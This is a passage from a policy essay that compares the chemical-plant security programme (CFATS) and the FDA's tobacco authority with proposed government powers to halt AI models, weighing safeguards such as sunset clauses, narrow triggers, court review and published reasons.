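The department was slow to put the rules into practice. Chemical Processing's *DHS Gets Serious about CFATS* describes an early attempt at enforcement, when officials sent orders to 18 companies that had missed a 120-day deadline for their security plans despite warnings. The companies had ten days to finish their plans or contest the order. After that they risked fines of up to $25,000 a day or a shutdown. At the time, the department had only just begun inspecting plants to approve their plans, and had received about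 1,600 plans, roughly a quarter of the number it expected.

Checks on employees took even longer. The standards required plants to identify workers with terrorist ties, but only the government could search its terrorist watchlist. DHS did not start a vetting programme until December 2015, eight years after it issued the rules, and did not extend it to every covered plant until July 2019. Members of Congress had meanwhile questioned how well the department was implementing the rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Facility Security*, a report to the Congress that sat in 2013 and 2014. The ban on prescribing measures may have added to the delays, because reviewers had to judge each plan as a whole instead of using a standard checklist.

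It is unclear whether, or how often, officials ordered a plant to stop operating. GAO considered analysing the programme's enforcement records in its 2026 review but found them too unreliable. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that ran the programme by the end, no longer kept them in a form that GAO could readily examine. CISA's penalty policy (2023) reserved shutdown orders for continuous failure to comply or other serious violations. The industry would hardly have campaigned to renew the law if officials had been closing plants arbitrarily, but its support is weaker evidence that they closed every plant they should have.

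### The emergency power of 2014

Congress replaced section 550 in December 2014 with the *Protecting and Securing Chemical Facilities from Terrorist Attacks Act of 2014*. The act kept the ban on prescribing measures and created a faster procedure that let lower-risk plants certify that their own security plans met the standards. It also added an emergency power that is closer to a halt power over AI than anything in the 2006 law.

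The secretary could close a plant immediately, without notice or a hearing, if there was an imminent threat of death, serious illness or severe injury. The threat could come from a violation or simply from the risk of a terrorist attack, so even a plant that obeyed every rule might have to close. U.S. Code's *Civil enforcement* (2017) sets out the conditions:

- The secretary could delegate the decision only to one named under secretary.
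- The order could go no further than was necessary to end the threat.
- It had to describe the threat in writing and explain how the plant could seek relief.
- The plant had 20 days to request a review. If the review was not complete 30 days after the request, the order lapsed unless the secretary found in writing that the threat continued.

The last condition was weaker than the provisional order Anthropic suggested, because the secretary could keep a plant closed by repeating his opinion, without a judge's approval. But a chemical company would at least have received an explanation, unlike Anthropic in June 2026.

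### How renewal failed

The 2014 act was set to expire after four years. When the term ended in January 2019, Congress extended it by 15 months. In 2020 several senators wanted to renew it for seven years, but Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican who preferred voluntary measures, agreed only to three. The Senate then passed the three-year extension by unanimous consent, according to *Senate Passes Three-Year CFATS Reauthorization* by ILTA, a trade association for companies that store liquids in bulk. The law would now expire on 27 July 2023, whereas a seven-year renewal would have lasted until 2027.

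The House had little time left when Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, introduced a two-year renewal on 6 July 2023. It passed the bill by 409 to 1 on 25 July. The Senate could pass it before the deadline only through a quick procedure that any senator could block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it on 26 July. Two supporters of the bill, the Democrat Gary Peters and the Republican James Lankford, were still trying to reach a deal with his office the next day. The Senate then left for its summer recess, and the programme lapsed on 28 July.

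Paul argued that the rules burdened businesses and kept small competitors out of the market. He also said GAO had found that much of the programme duplicated other agencies' work. This overstated GAO's findings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). In 2021 GAO compared the standards with eight other federal programmes and found that six had some requirements that overlapped with the standards for certain plants. It also found possible gaps where the law excluded plants. Congress could have removed the overlap without ending the programme.

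Paul's argument about competition was more serious. It resembles Peltzman's point that useful safety rules can still favour large firms. Trade groups representing both large and small companies supported renewal, but they spoke for businesses already in the market, and Paul was worried about companies that had never entered it. But the department regulated only about 7 percent of chemical plants as high-risk, so many new companies would not have faced the full requirements.

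Paul predicted that "nobody will notice" the lapse. In an interview quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*, he asked whether companies were going to "run out and tear down their fence". Mark Green, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, said he guessed the lapse would show what happens without the programme, which he had already asked GAO to study.

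### What stopped

CISA cancelled its inspections and moved its roughly 100 chemical inspectors to ChemLock, a voluntary programme of advice and training. Plants no longer had to report dangerous chemicals or follow their security plans, though CISA urged them to keep their protections in place. The agency also closed the website where companies submitted names to be checked against the watchlist.

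Companies missed the vetting most. When the law lapsed, the government was continuously checking about 500,000 plant workers and visitors against the watchlist, and had found 13 who were on it. That is a small number, and being on the list does not prove that someone was planning an attack. But the checks cost only about $500,000 a year, and companies could not do them on their own.

No one yet knows whether Paul was right about the fences. By June 2026, CISA had not assessed how the lapse affected security, and it can no longer make companies provide the information it would need to do so.

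### The campaign to restore it

The industry almost immediately asked Congress to restore the programme. That September, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) urged the Senate to pass the House bill, and the American Chemistry Council told Congress to "act quickly to reinstate CFATS" on its page *Congress Must Act*. 3E reported that Lee tried to add a renewal to the annual defence bill, with support from chemical distributors. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee would have set aside $70 million to run the programme. Congress had not restored the law by September 2026.

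By then DHS had lost many of the people who knew the plants. GAO counted 214 CISA staff working on chemical security at the end of fiscal 2024 and 52 a year later, after the Trump administration's cuts to the federal workforce. CISA stopped most of its voluntary site assessments. Company representatives told GAO that they had once been able to discuss weaknesses candidly with officials they knew, without fear of penalties, but no longer knew whom to call.

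GAO recommended that CISA find a way for companies to have workers vetted voluntarily. DHS refused in August 2026, citing legal and privacy problems and a lack of resources, although its officials had urged the law's return three years earlier. Even if Congress had renewed the law, these staff cuts might have left few people to inspect the plants, so a regulator can lose its capacity to enforce a law even if the law doesn't expire.

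### Who benefits from an expiry date

The chemical programme lapsed because the House acted late and a single senator, Rand Paul, objected at the last moment, not because Congress found that it had failed. Paul's objection does not fully explain why the programme was not renewed in the years that followed, since the Senate could have set aside time to debate the bill and vote on it. But once the law had expired, it would stay expired unless supporters could get the bill onto a crowded agenda.

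A sunset clause changes who has to persuade Congress. Without one, a company harmed by a hostile regulator must get a new law through both chambers and past a possible presidential veto, whereas with one it may need only a single sympathetic senator to block the power's renewal. This is valuable protection against entrenched misuse. But a senator can just as easily end a power that works well, or demand concessions for keeping it, and a developer with a dangerous model would have a strong reason to look for a senator willing to do so.

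The danger of an accidental lapse depends partly on when the law expires. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS and Congress* (2023), Lee's bill as introduced would have set the next expiry for 30 September 2025, the end of the government's financial year. Supporters could then have attached further extensions to spending bills that Congress had to pass. The Chamber of Commerce gave the expiry date in the House-passed version as 27 July 2025, again in midsummer.

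A lapse could also do more immediate harm in AI than in the chemical industry. A chemical plant's fence stays up after the law requiring it expires, but a developer might be free to release a blocked model the day after a halt power lapsed, unless the law kept existing orders in force. The June 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act would have ended developers' duties after three years, the same term Congress first gave the chemical programme. Three years would be a long time for a developer to wait for relief from a hostile order.

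## Philip Morris and the Food and Drug Administration's power over tobacco

Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, campaigned from 2001 for a law to put cigarettes under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Like the chemical companies, it wanted federal rules for its whole industry, but it was not focused on safety. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that it and other cigarette makers had violated the racketeering laws. An appeals court upheld her ruling on 22 May 2009, finding "deceits perpetrated with knowledge of their falsity". Three weeks later Congress passed the law Philip Morris wanted. The company's motives are a poor guide to an AI developer's, but it thought hard about how to limit a regulator, and officials under three presidents have since used the power the law gave the FDA.

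### Why the market leader wanted a regulator

The FDA first tried to regulate cigarettes in 1996, by treating them as devices for delivering a drug, nicotine. Philip Morris opposed this because drugs and medical devices must be safe and effective. No cigarette could meet that test, so the agency would have had to ban them all. The Supreme Court accepted this argument in 2000 and struck down the FDA's rule. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* describes a white paper from 2001 in which Philip Morris asked for a separate law on cigarettes. One of the white paper's principles was that "regulation should not equal prohibition".

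The company's lawyers had worked out the strategy by 1998. In a memo from that year, quoted by Landman, the Philip Morris lawyer Mark Berlind recommended seeking regulation to preserve the policy of letting adults accept the risks of smoking. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*, cite another 1998 company paper, whose plan would have made the government responsible for informing smokers of those risks. They suspect that Philip Morris also hoped to shift legal liability. If a smoker sued, the company could point out that a federal agency had approved its warnings. The act left state product-liability law unchanged, so the company gained an argument to use in court but no immunity.

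Reputation was another motive. In 1996 Philip Morris began an 11-year plan, Project Sunrise, to be seen as a responsible company again. Berlind later told Convenience Store News, in *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*, that supporting the bill would strengthen the company's reputation as the "most responsible" cigarette manufacturer. Philip Morris's own market research found that 63 percent of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes could be safe, according to UCSF's *study shows philip morris pursued tobacco regulation enhance its image* (2005). The final act prohibited companies from implying that the FDA endorsed their products, but Glantz and colleagues doubted that this could stop a company from truthfully saying that the FDA regulated it.

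The company also wanted uniform federal standards, which would make its business more predictable. It already had 50.4 percent of the American cigarette market in late 2008, according to the Washington Examiner's *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat ‘tobacco industry’*. Its main rivals, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, had about 38 percent between them. Both companies said they supported regulation in principle but opposed this bill, because smokers who saw few advertisements would probably keep buying the brand they knew. Opponents called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", and a Morningstar analyst told Oneindia (2007) that Reynolds did not want to be stuck with a 10 percent share for Camel.

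The rivals had an obvious interest in saying this, but some of the industry's fiercest critics agreed. Glantz and colleagues thought even a perfect law would benefit Philip Morris, because any regulation tends to preserve the status quo and Philip Morris was the market leader.

### Why health groups accepted the bargain

Smoking was killing more than 400,000 Americans a year, yet cigarettes were exempt from ordinary consumer-protection laws. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and its allies believed only the FDA had the expertise to regulate cigarettes, and that no bill would pass without the support of Philip Morris, the industry's largest company. They were still prepared to reject a weak bill, because it would invite a lawsuit against every measure and shield the companies from liability.

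Some earlier bills would have stopped the FDA from making cigarettes "unacceptable for adult consumption", a limit the industry had considered essential. They won this argument, the most important one, and the 2009 bill contained no such limit.

Glantz and colleagues thought the health groups had still settled for too little. The groups had negotiated the main terms when Republicans seemed likely to control Washington for years, and did not reopen them after Barack Obama won the 2008 election. Earlier compromises had also turned out badly. In 1965 the industry accepted warning labels in return for a ban on state and local controls on cigarette advertising. In 1970 it accepted a ban on its television and radio commercials, which also ended the requirement that broadcasters carry free anti-smoking messages, which had been hurting sales.

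### The terms of the 2009 act

The House passed the final version of the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act by 307 votes to 97 and the Senate by 79 to 17, according to CSP Daily News' *obama bound*. Obama signed it on 22 June 2009.

A company now needed the FDA's permission to sell a new tobacco product. It had to show that selling the product was "appropriate for the protection of the public health", counting the effects on both users and nonusers of tobacco. The FDA was supposed to decide within 180 days. A company could avoid the full review if its product was substantially equivalent to one already on sale or only a minor modification of it.

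Tobacco products on the market on 15 February 2007 did not need FDA permission. The Congressional Research Service found it hard to imagine a new conventional cigarette passing the public-health test, so the cutoff date protected Marlboro and kept out new competitors. But the FDA could order changes to existing products if it could show that the changes would protect public health.

The act left two such changes to Congress alone. According to the statutory text reproduced by CustomsMobile, the health secretary may not ban "all cigarettes" or all products in several other listed categories, such as cigars and smokeless tobacco. The secretary also may not require "the reduction of nicotine yields of a tobacco product to zero".

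The act also banned flavoured cigarettes, except menthol ones. Menthols made up more than a quarter of the market, and over three-quarters of Black smokers chose them. Many observers thought the exception was made to win Philip Morris's support. But the FDA could ban menthol later if the evidence justified it.

Fees from manufacturers paid for all this work. States could still restrict or ban tobacco sales but could not set their own manufacturing standards. Anyone harmed by a new product standard or a refused application had 30 days to challenge it in a federal appeals court. Before setting a standard, the FDA had to consider whether it was technically achievable and would create a black market. Glantz and colleagues predicted that these requirements would lead to years of lawsuits.

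### Menthol and nicotine

The FDA's scientific advisers concluded in 2011 that removing menthol cigarettes from the market would benefit public health, but the agency did not propose a ban until April 2022, under President Joe Biden. It sent the final rule to the White House in October 2023, and the administration delayed it as the 2024 election approached. The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 21 January 2025, a day after taking office. By then Massachusetts and California had banned the sale of menthol cigarettes, using a power the act left to the states.

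The effort to limit nicotine took a similar course. In July 2017, during Trump's first term, FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb announced a plan to make cigarettes minimally addictive. Critics had long argued that smokers would inhale more deeply to get the same dose, while supporters thought this would be impossible if the nicotine level were low enough. The FDA proposed its *Tobacco Product Standard for Nicotine Yield* on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office. It would have limited nicotine to 0.7 milligrams per gram of tobacco, about 96 percent less than in a typical cigarette. The agency estimated that this would keep 48 million young people from starting to smoke by 2100. The FDA does not appear to have issued a final rule.

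### The Juul decisions

E-cigarettes were barely on the market when Congress wrote the act. The FDA extended its authority to them in 2016 but let companies keep selling products already on sale while it reviewed them. One of these was Juul, which became very popular with teenagers. In December 2018 Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris, paid $12.8 billion for 35 percent of Juul, although the FDA had not authorised any of its products.

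On 23 June 2022, after almost two years of review, the FDA refused Juul's applications and ordered its products off the market. The FDA said the company's data on whether harmful chemicals might leak from the pods were insufficient and contradictory, though it knew of no immediate hazard. Juul replied that the agency had overlooked thousands of pages of evidence. An appeals court suspended the order the next day. On 5 July the FDA suspended it too, because scientific questions needed more review. The FDA withdrew the refusal in June 2024 and in July 2025 authorised Juul's device with tobacco and menthol pods.

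The FDA's refusal to authorize Juul is the closest parallel in the tobacco case to withdrawing an AI model. The FDA had the evidence and plenty of time, yet it began to doubt its decision within two weeks. Some members of Congress had pressed it to act against Juul, but the refusal looks more incompetent than hostile. Juul benefited greatly from direct access to a court that could suspend the order. It got relief in one day, while Anthropic waited 17 days for an injunction in its dispute with the Pentagon.

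Altria did much worse. In March 2023 it gave up its stake in Juul, which it had valued at only $250 million at the end of 2022, for a licence to some of Juul's technology. The FDA's refusal explains little of this loss, because lawsuits and falling sales had already led Altria to cut its valuation of the stake to $1.7 billion by the end of 2021.

### Refusals, delays and a change of policy

The FDA has rejected tens of millions of applications for vapes and nicotine pouches. Many applicants complained that it had told them to provide one kind of evidence and then refused them for lacking another. In April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in a case about flavoured vapes, holding that the refusals were consistent enough with the agency's earlier guidance. In June it ruled that shops could also challenge a refusal, so manufacturers can more easily find a plaintiff in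 a part of the country with sympathetic judges.

The companies kept suing. *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule* (Anderson, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court covering Texas, overturned FDA refusals affecting more than 1.2 million flavoured vaping products. The court reasoned that the FDA had imposed a "de facto ban". According to Law360's *5th Circ. Tells FDA To 'Rethink' Rule Behind E-Cig Rejection*, the court treated the repeated refusals as a rule that the agency should have opened to public comment.

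In April 2025 the Trump administration cut about 3,500 jobs at the FDA and removed the head of its tobacco centre. Because tobacco industry fees funded the centre, cuts there saved taxpayers little money.

The administration then relaxed the rules. On 6 May 2026 the FDA approved fruit-flavoured vapes made by Glas. CBS News' *Marty Makary resigns as FDA commissioner after internal tensions* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the commissioner, Marty Makary, had refused to approve them until Trump pressured him. Makary resigned on 12 May. One source attributed his departure to the vaping dispute, but anti-abortion groups had also demanded his removal, and many of his staff were glad he left. In June an FDA memo raised doubts about the approval. ABC News' *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (2026) reported that the fruit flavours were not significantly better than tobacco flavour.

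A six-page policy published the same month as the approval went further by letting companies launch certain vapes and pouches before the FDA had fully reviewed them. Some officials who enforced the vaping rules learned of it only the night before, according to the Associated Press' *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026), and the public had no chance to comment. *Big Tobacco comes out on top after FDA shake-up* (Abutaleb, Rumney and Prentice, 2026) cites current and former officials who thought the policy could bring hundreds more products to market. In July, paediatricians, health groups and parents sued to stop it (Law360, *Parents, Docs Sue FDA Over E-Cig Enforcement Guidance*).

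This did not satisfy Altria, which sued the FDA on 2 September. *Altria sues FDA over tobacco product review system* (Rumney and Stempel, 2026) reports its complaint that the agency has never met the 180-day deadline. Some applications have waited more than six years, while foreign companies that ignore the law have taken market share. Subsidiaries of R.J. Reynolds, once the bill's leading opponent, asked to join the suit, according to Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule*.

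On 28 September the FDA (2026) announced that it intended to replace its review rules, citing the lawsuit and the spread of illegal products. It promised to keep applying the public-health standard, which only Congress can change. Raw Story's *Ex-Trump health official breaks from admin to go public with corruption claims* (2026) reports that in November Makary accused the White House of giving in to industry lobbyists. A week later the White House withdrew its nominee to succeed him, according to Scripps News' *White House pulls FDA nominee Heidi Overton after wavering support* (2026).

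### Whether the company and the public gained

The law did not lock in Philip Morris's market share as its rivals had feared. The share slipped from about 50 percent in 2008 to about 46 percent in 2024, and Reynolds bought Lorillard in 2015 to become a stronger competitor. But Philip Morris still leads by a wide margin. Its cigarette sales fell from about 149 billion in 2009 to 69 billion in 2024, yet Altria's profit from smoked products roughly doubled because it kept raising prices. Raising prices was safer because new cigarette brands could not easily enter the market and undercut it.

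Altria has had far less success in replacing cigarettes. It lost nearly all of its investment in Juul, and its nicotine pouches are held up in the review system that Philip Morris helped create. Reason's *The FDA promises to streamline the dauntingly complex rules* (2026), which favours looser regulation, points out that cigarettes do not face many of the requirements that apply to these less harmful products. The company probably gained on balance, since it still earns most of its money from cigarettes, but the advantage shrinks as smokers switch to other products.

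The public's gain is harder to measure. Federal surveys found that 20.6 percent of American adults smoked in 2009 and 11.6 percent in 2022. The rate had been falling by about a third of a percentage point a year since 1997, and after 2009 it fell about twice as fast. But Congress also more than doubled the federal cigarette tax in 2009, states restricted smoking, and many smokers switched to vapes. The FDA never put its strongest powers, over menthol and nicotine, into effect. The act's limits on marketing and new cigarettes probably helped, though much less than health groups had hoped.

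Even the large graphic warnings that Congress ordered in 2009 have been delayed by lawsuits. In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit upheld another delay, finding that the FDA had probably exceeded its authority by adding two new warnings (Law360's *5th Circ. Backs Delay Of FDA's 11-Warning Cigarette Rule*).

### Which limits held

The exemption for existing products was the most durable provision because it depended only on a date, which left officials nothing to decide or reinterpret. It has been valuable to Philip Morris for 17 years because Marlboro does not become obsolete. A similar exemption for existing AI models would be worth much less to a developer, whose best model may be obsolete within a year. It would also prevent officials from acting if someone discovered a new danger in an exempt model.

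No administration has tried to ban all cigarettes or reduce nicotine to zero, so in that sense the rule reserving those powers to Congress has held too. But the 2025 proposal would have removed about 96 percent of the nicotine without breaking that rule, and an election did more to protect Philip Morris than the rule's wording did. A law that forbade an agency to ban all frontier models would be just as easy to get around, because officials could halt each model separately or set a test that none could pass. A limit based on a measure's effects, like the one the industry lost, is harder to evade, but the health groups resisted it because it gives companies grounds to challenge almost anything the agency does.

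The 180-day deadline failed because the act attached no penalty to missing it. A new product stayed off the legal market until the FDA decided. Under the Air Commerce Act of 1926, by contrast, a suspension became invalid if the commerce secretary missed a deadline. Developers would need a similar rule for a halt on an AI model, but it would be dangerous if a harmful model could be released because an understaffed agency missed a deadline.

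Philip Morris focused on stopping the FDA from doing too much, and the act did little to make the agency enforce its own rules. Officials could therefore let products onto the market in May 2026 without any change to the statute. A developer that wants a halt power to restrain reckless competitors faces the same problem, because officials might not use it. The developer could ask Congress to let outsiders sue when officials ignore a dangerous model, as the paediatricians sued over vapes, but the model might remain in use until the court ruled.

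## Which safeguards held and which failed

Legislators in the eight cases limited officials in different ways, with mixed results. The last column of the table gives the condition that most affected what officials did.

| Case | Who asked | Resulting power | Main conditions | Who later held it | How they used it | Condition that mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon and Anthropic, 2026 | No AI developer | Excluding suppliers from defence systems | Written findings, notice, no milder option available | Pete Hegseth | Against Anthropic, after a contract dispute | The word "adversary" in one of the two laws |
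| Export order, June 2026 | Anthropic, for a different power | Licence requirement under a 2018 export law | Few that a court could enforce | Howard Lutnick | An 18-day order that took two models offline | None |
| AI bills, 2024 to 2026 | Anthropic and some legislators, on different terms | None yet | Imminent harm, a judge's approval | Nobody | Not at all | Untested |
| Railroads | Some railroads and many shippers | Control of rates | Enforcement through courts, fixed terms, party balance | Later commissioners | Refused rate increases in 1911 and 1917 | Court enforcement, until Congress removed it in 1906 |
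| Aviation | Airlines and manufacturers | Certifying and grounding aircraft, later control of routes | Hearings with deadlines, later fixed terms | Commerce Department, Civil Aeronautics Board, FAA | Grounded the Fokker in 1931, hesitated over the 737 MAX in 2019 | Route certificates, which protected airlines but kept out rivals |
| Embryo research | Scientists | Licensing research and IVF clinics | 14-day limit, lay majority, appeals | Members appointed by ministers | Licensed research, searched two clinics unlawfully | The 14-day limit |
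| Chemical plants | Large chemical companies | Security rules, plant closures | No prescribed measures, expiry date | Department of Homeland Security | Reviewed plans slowly, left no reliable record of closures | The expiry date |
| Tobacco | Philip Morris and health groups | Approving new products, setting standards for all | Exemption for existing products, no total ban, 180-day deadline | FDA officials under three presidents | Refused Juul and reversed itself, left menthol alone | The exemption for existing products |

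These eight cases cannot show how often such powers go wrong, because they were chosen for what each reveals about a safeguard. A regulator that did its job quietly for 50 years would have revealed less. Three of the cases also involve the same company, so the eight are hardly independent.

Several of the conditions that held were dates or time limits that anyone could check, such as the tobacco cutoff date and the 14-day limit on embryos. But the FDA's 180-day deadline was just as precise and still failed.

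### A narrow trigger

A trigger limits the reasons for which officials may act. The Pentagon case comes close to testing how much a trigger's wording matters, because Hegseth used two laws against the same company on the same day. Judge Lin's ruling relied on the word "adversary" in section 3252. Section 4713 refers to "any person" who may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. According to CCIA, the computer industry association that supported Anthropic, the D.C. Circuit took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arrange, operate or control, and "deny" to mean decline to grant.

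On that reading, Anthropic was a risk because it trains Claude to refuse some tasks. The judges accepted that its intentions might be noble, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. Judge Henderson, dissenting, inferred from neighbouring words such as "sabotage" that Congress meant deliberate deception. She warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

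Developers should therefore not count on judges to infer a law's purpose. If a halt power is meant only for catastrophic risks, the statute should say that criticising the government or refusing a contract can never be grounds for using it.

A narrow trigger may not cover a danger nobody foresaw. Anthropic expects the list of four risks in its own framework to need adjusting as models change. If the agency can adjust the list, a hostile official can add a risk that suits him, but if only Congress can, a new danger may go uncovered for years.

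### Outside evidence

Officials cannot declare a danger on their own authority if an independent evaluator must find it first. The Pentagon had no such requirement. In June 2025 it helped clear Claude for sensitive unclassified work at the highest levels of cloud security. It first identified a supply-chain risk on 2 March 2026, three days after Hegseth announced one, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

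Whoever chooses the evaluator can influence the finding. Anthropic's framework suggests that agencies rate evaluators on criteria set in advance and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, especially when the stakes are high. Neither the company nor officials could then choose the evaluator, though officials could still manipulate the ratings. Anthropic also hopes that a government agency will eventually be able to evaluate models itself, and perhaps replace the outside evaluators. Gaining that ability would make officials more competent, but replacing the outside evaluators would remove a check on hostile officials.

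Requiring outside evidence does the most harm when the evaluator is wrong. If officials can act only on the evaluator's report, they must leave a dangerous model in use even when intelligence agencies know something the evaluator does not. A law could instead let officials present their own evidence to a judge, but then the judge becomes the main protection against misuse.

### A court order before or after action

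Whether court review comes before or after a halt determines who is harmed by delay. A dangerous model stays in use during the case if officials need a judge's approval to halt it, while a safe model stays offline if the company has to sue to lift the halt. Juul, suing afterwards, won a suspension of the FDA's order in one day, whereas the airlines that lost their mail contracts in 1934 were in court until 1942. Officials who must go to court first can ask Congress to make companies sue afterwards instead, as it did with the railroads in 1906.

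Courts also differ in how much of the government's case they accept. From 1984, under the *Chevron* deference rule, federal judges had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. This helps a company that thinks an agency has exceeded its powers, but it may not help much, because a judge may still agree with the agency's reading and Congress can still explicitly give an agency discretion. A law that allowed a halt whenever "the secretary determines" that a model is dangerous would leave a judge less to decide than one that required the model to be dangerous.

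*Loper Bright* might not have helped Anthropic in June 2026. The Supreme Court based that decision on the Administrative Procedure Act, and Congress exempted the export-control law from that act's rules on judicial review.

Judges are also more cautious in national security cases. The D.C. Circuit said it owed the Pentagon "more deference" on such assessments. The law required Hegseth to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. He had not examined each contractor's uses of Claude, but the judges accepted that he could avoid the delay and expense of doing so by making "a clean break". A requirement to consider milder measures is weak protection if delay and expense are enough to justify rejecting them.

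Lin also accepted that the government deserved deference on security, but she found that the officials' own words contradicted their stated reasons, and she called their security claim an "empty invocation". Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* uses the dispute to argue for reconciling two Supreme Court decisions. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Court upheld travel restrictions on several mostly Muslim countries on security grounds, despite Trump's earlier calls to keep Muslims out. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), it rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the explanation seemed contrived. The distinction between expertise and pretext is sensible, but a court can apply it only if it has evidence of the real motive, and a more discreet official than Hegseth would leave less evidence.

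In its October draft, Anthropic tried to solve this by requiring the judge to decide without deferring to the agency. That would make a hostile order harder to defend, but the judge would have to weigh technical evidence without relying on the agency's expertise and might refuse a necessary order.

### A provisional order that lapses

A provisional order works well against a cyberattack in progress, and it limits how long a company has to wait for relief. Lutnick's June order instead applied until his department sent another letter changing or withdrawing it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. A 14-day provisional order would have lapsed on 26 June unless a judge upheld it. That is only four days before Lutnick withdrew the actual order, but Anthropic would have negotiated knowing that the restrictions were about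 to end, and might not have accepted commitments covering its future models.

Officials can get around the limit by reissuing the same order, as British embryo law and the American chemical security law of 2014 in effect let them do. A halt law could prevent this by forbidding a second order on the same evidence.

The 14-day limit is dangerous if a court is slow. A judge faced with thousands of pages about a model's capabilities might need longer, and the developer could release the model again in the meantime. Congress could let the judge extend the order briefly while considering the evidence, which would make the judge, not the agency, responsible for the delay.

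### Equal treatment

An equal-treatment rule would make officials justify halting one company's model while leaving a comparable one on the market. In June 2026, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. In the Pentagon case, it conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other opaque model. A strict version of the rule would have made that concession very damaging to the government's case.

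But officials could reply that no two models are quite alike. Fable might have had a weaker safeguard or a more capable model behind it, and Anthropic could not easily disprove this without its rivals' test results. The rule therefore needs to let a judge see those results without giving them to a competitor. Officials could also write a rule that looked general but affected only one company.

Equal treatment could also delay an urgent halt. If three models share a flaw but officials have evidence against only one, officials should not have to prove the danger in all three before acting. The law could let them halt that model and require them to test the others within a fixed period.

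### Published reasons

Officials who must publish their reasons cannot change them without someone noticing. The Pentagon's written record, for example, made it obvious that the government had changed its argument against Anthropic in court. Other developers can also learn from published reasons what to avoid. After the June order, the Cato Institute (2026) complained that almost nobody had expected export controls to apply to a model's users. It thought developers would now have to keep watching for other "creative" uses of the law.

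Reasons protect a company much less if they come after the decision. Under Secretary Michael wrote his memorandum after Trump and Hegseth had announced Anthropic's punishment. The D.C. Circuit treated late notice as harmless. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting material on 19 March, more than two weeks after the exclusion, and on 3 June Hegseth refused to reconsider. Because Anthropic had by then argued its case and lost, the judges held that the lack of an earlier hearing had not hurt it. On that logic, an agency can usually make up for a missing hearing by holding one after it has decided. To prevent this, a statute would have to say that an order without reasons is invalid from the start.

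Publishing everything would be reckless if the reason for a halt was a working method of attack. Officials could publish a summary and give the details only to the developer and a judge. They could abuse this secrecy by classifying the whole case, so the judge would need the power to order more of it released.

### Sunsets

Legislatures have used temporary laws for centuries. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen 2007) finds that a very large share of the laws Congress passes have expiry dates. The Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton argued in *Federalist* 26 that this limit would force Congress to reconsider the army regularly and give the opposition a chance to alert the public. In the First Congress, Elbridge Gerry argued for putting an expiry date on a tax law because, without one, the president or a single chamber could block its repeal.

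Gersen thinks temporary laws are especially suitable for newly recognised risks, because legislators can correct their first response once they know more. AI seems to be such a risk. But Gersen doubts Hamilton was right to expect serious reviews. Legislators may pass a temporary law more readily than a permanent one and then scrutinise it less when it comes up for renewal.

Expiry dates have a mixed record. Amid intense debate over the USA PATRIOT Act, the surveillance law that followed the attacks of September 2001, Congress extended the expiring provisions for three months in late 2005 and renewed most of them in March 2006. It let the 1994 ban on certain assault weapons expire after ten years, despite proposals to make it permanent. It extended the chemical security law several times before the law lapsed in 2023. These examples are too few and too prominent to give a renewal rate, but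 they show that an expiry date can end a law and that Congress can renew most of a law despite intense debate.

Kysar (2011), in *Lasting legislation*, is more critical of expiry dates than Gersen is. She argues that they lack the benefits supporters claim and harm the political process. The Archbridge Institute, which wants to revive sunset policies, reports a similar problem in American states that reviewed their agencies on a schedule. The first reviews removed weak agencies or curbed their drift. Agencies then learned to survive the process, and later reviews became routine.

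Others see expiry dates as a way to stop Congress neglecting old statutes. The Regulatory Review's *Reinvigorating Congressional Reauthorization* describes a proposal by the law professors Jonathan Adler and Christopher Walker to make agencies' statutory powers expire unless Congress renews them. They worry that agencies use old statutes to deal with problems Congress never considered. The June order illustrates this concern, since Commerce applied a 2018 law to a kind of product that barely existed when Congress passed the law. But the proposal depends on Congress acting on time. *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* (Lauenroth, 2025) favours sunsets but treats congressional dysfunction as an objection that needs an answer.

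Even a sunset clause that kept existing orders in force for a while would not help a company that an official targeted in the first year.

### Insulation after Trump v. Slaughter

Fixed terms and protection from dismissal are supposed to stop a president from using a regulator against an enemy. These protections rested on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), without a cause that the statute recognised. The Supreme Court held that Congress could forbid this because the commission's work was more like a legislature's or a court's than the executive's.

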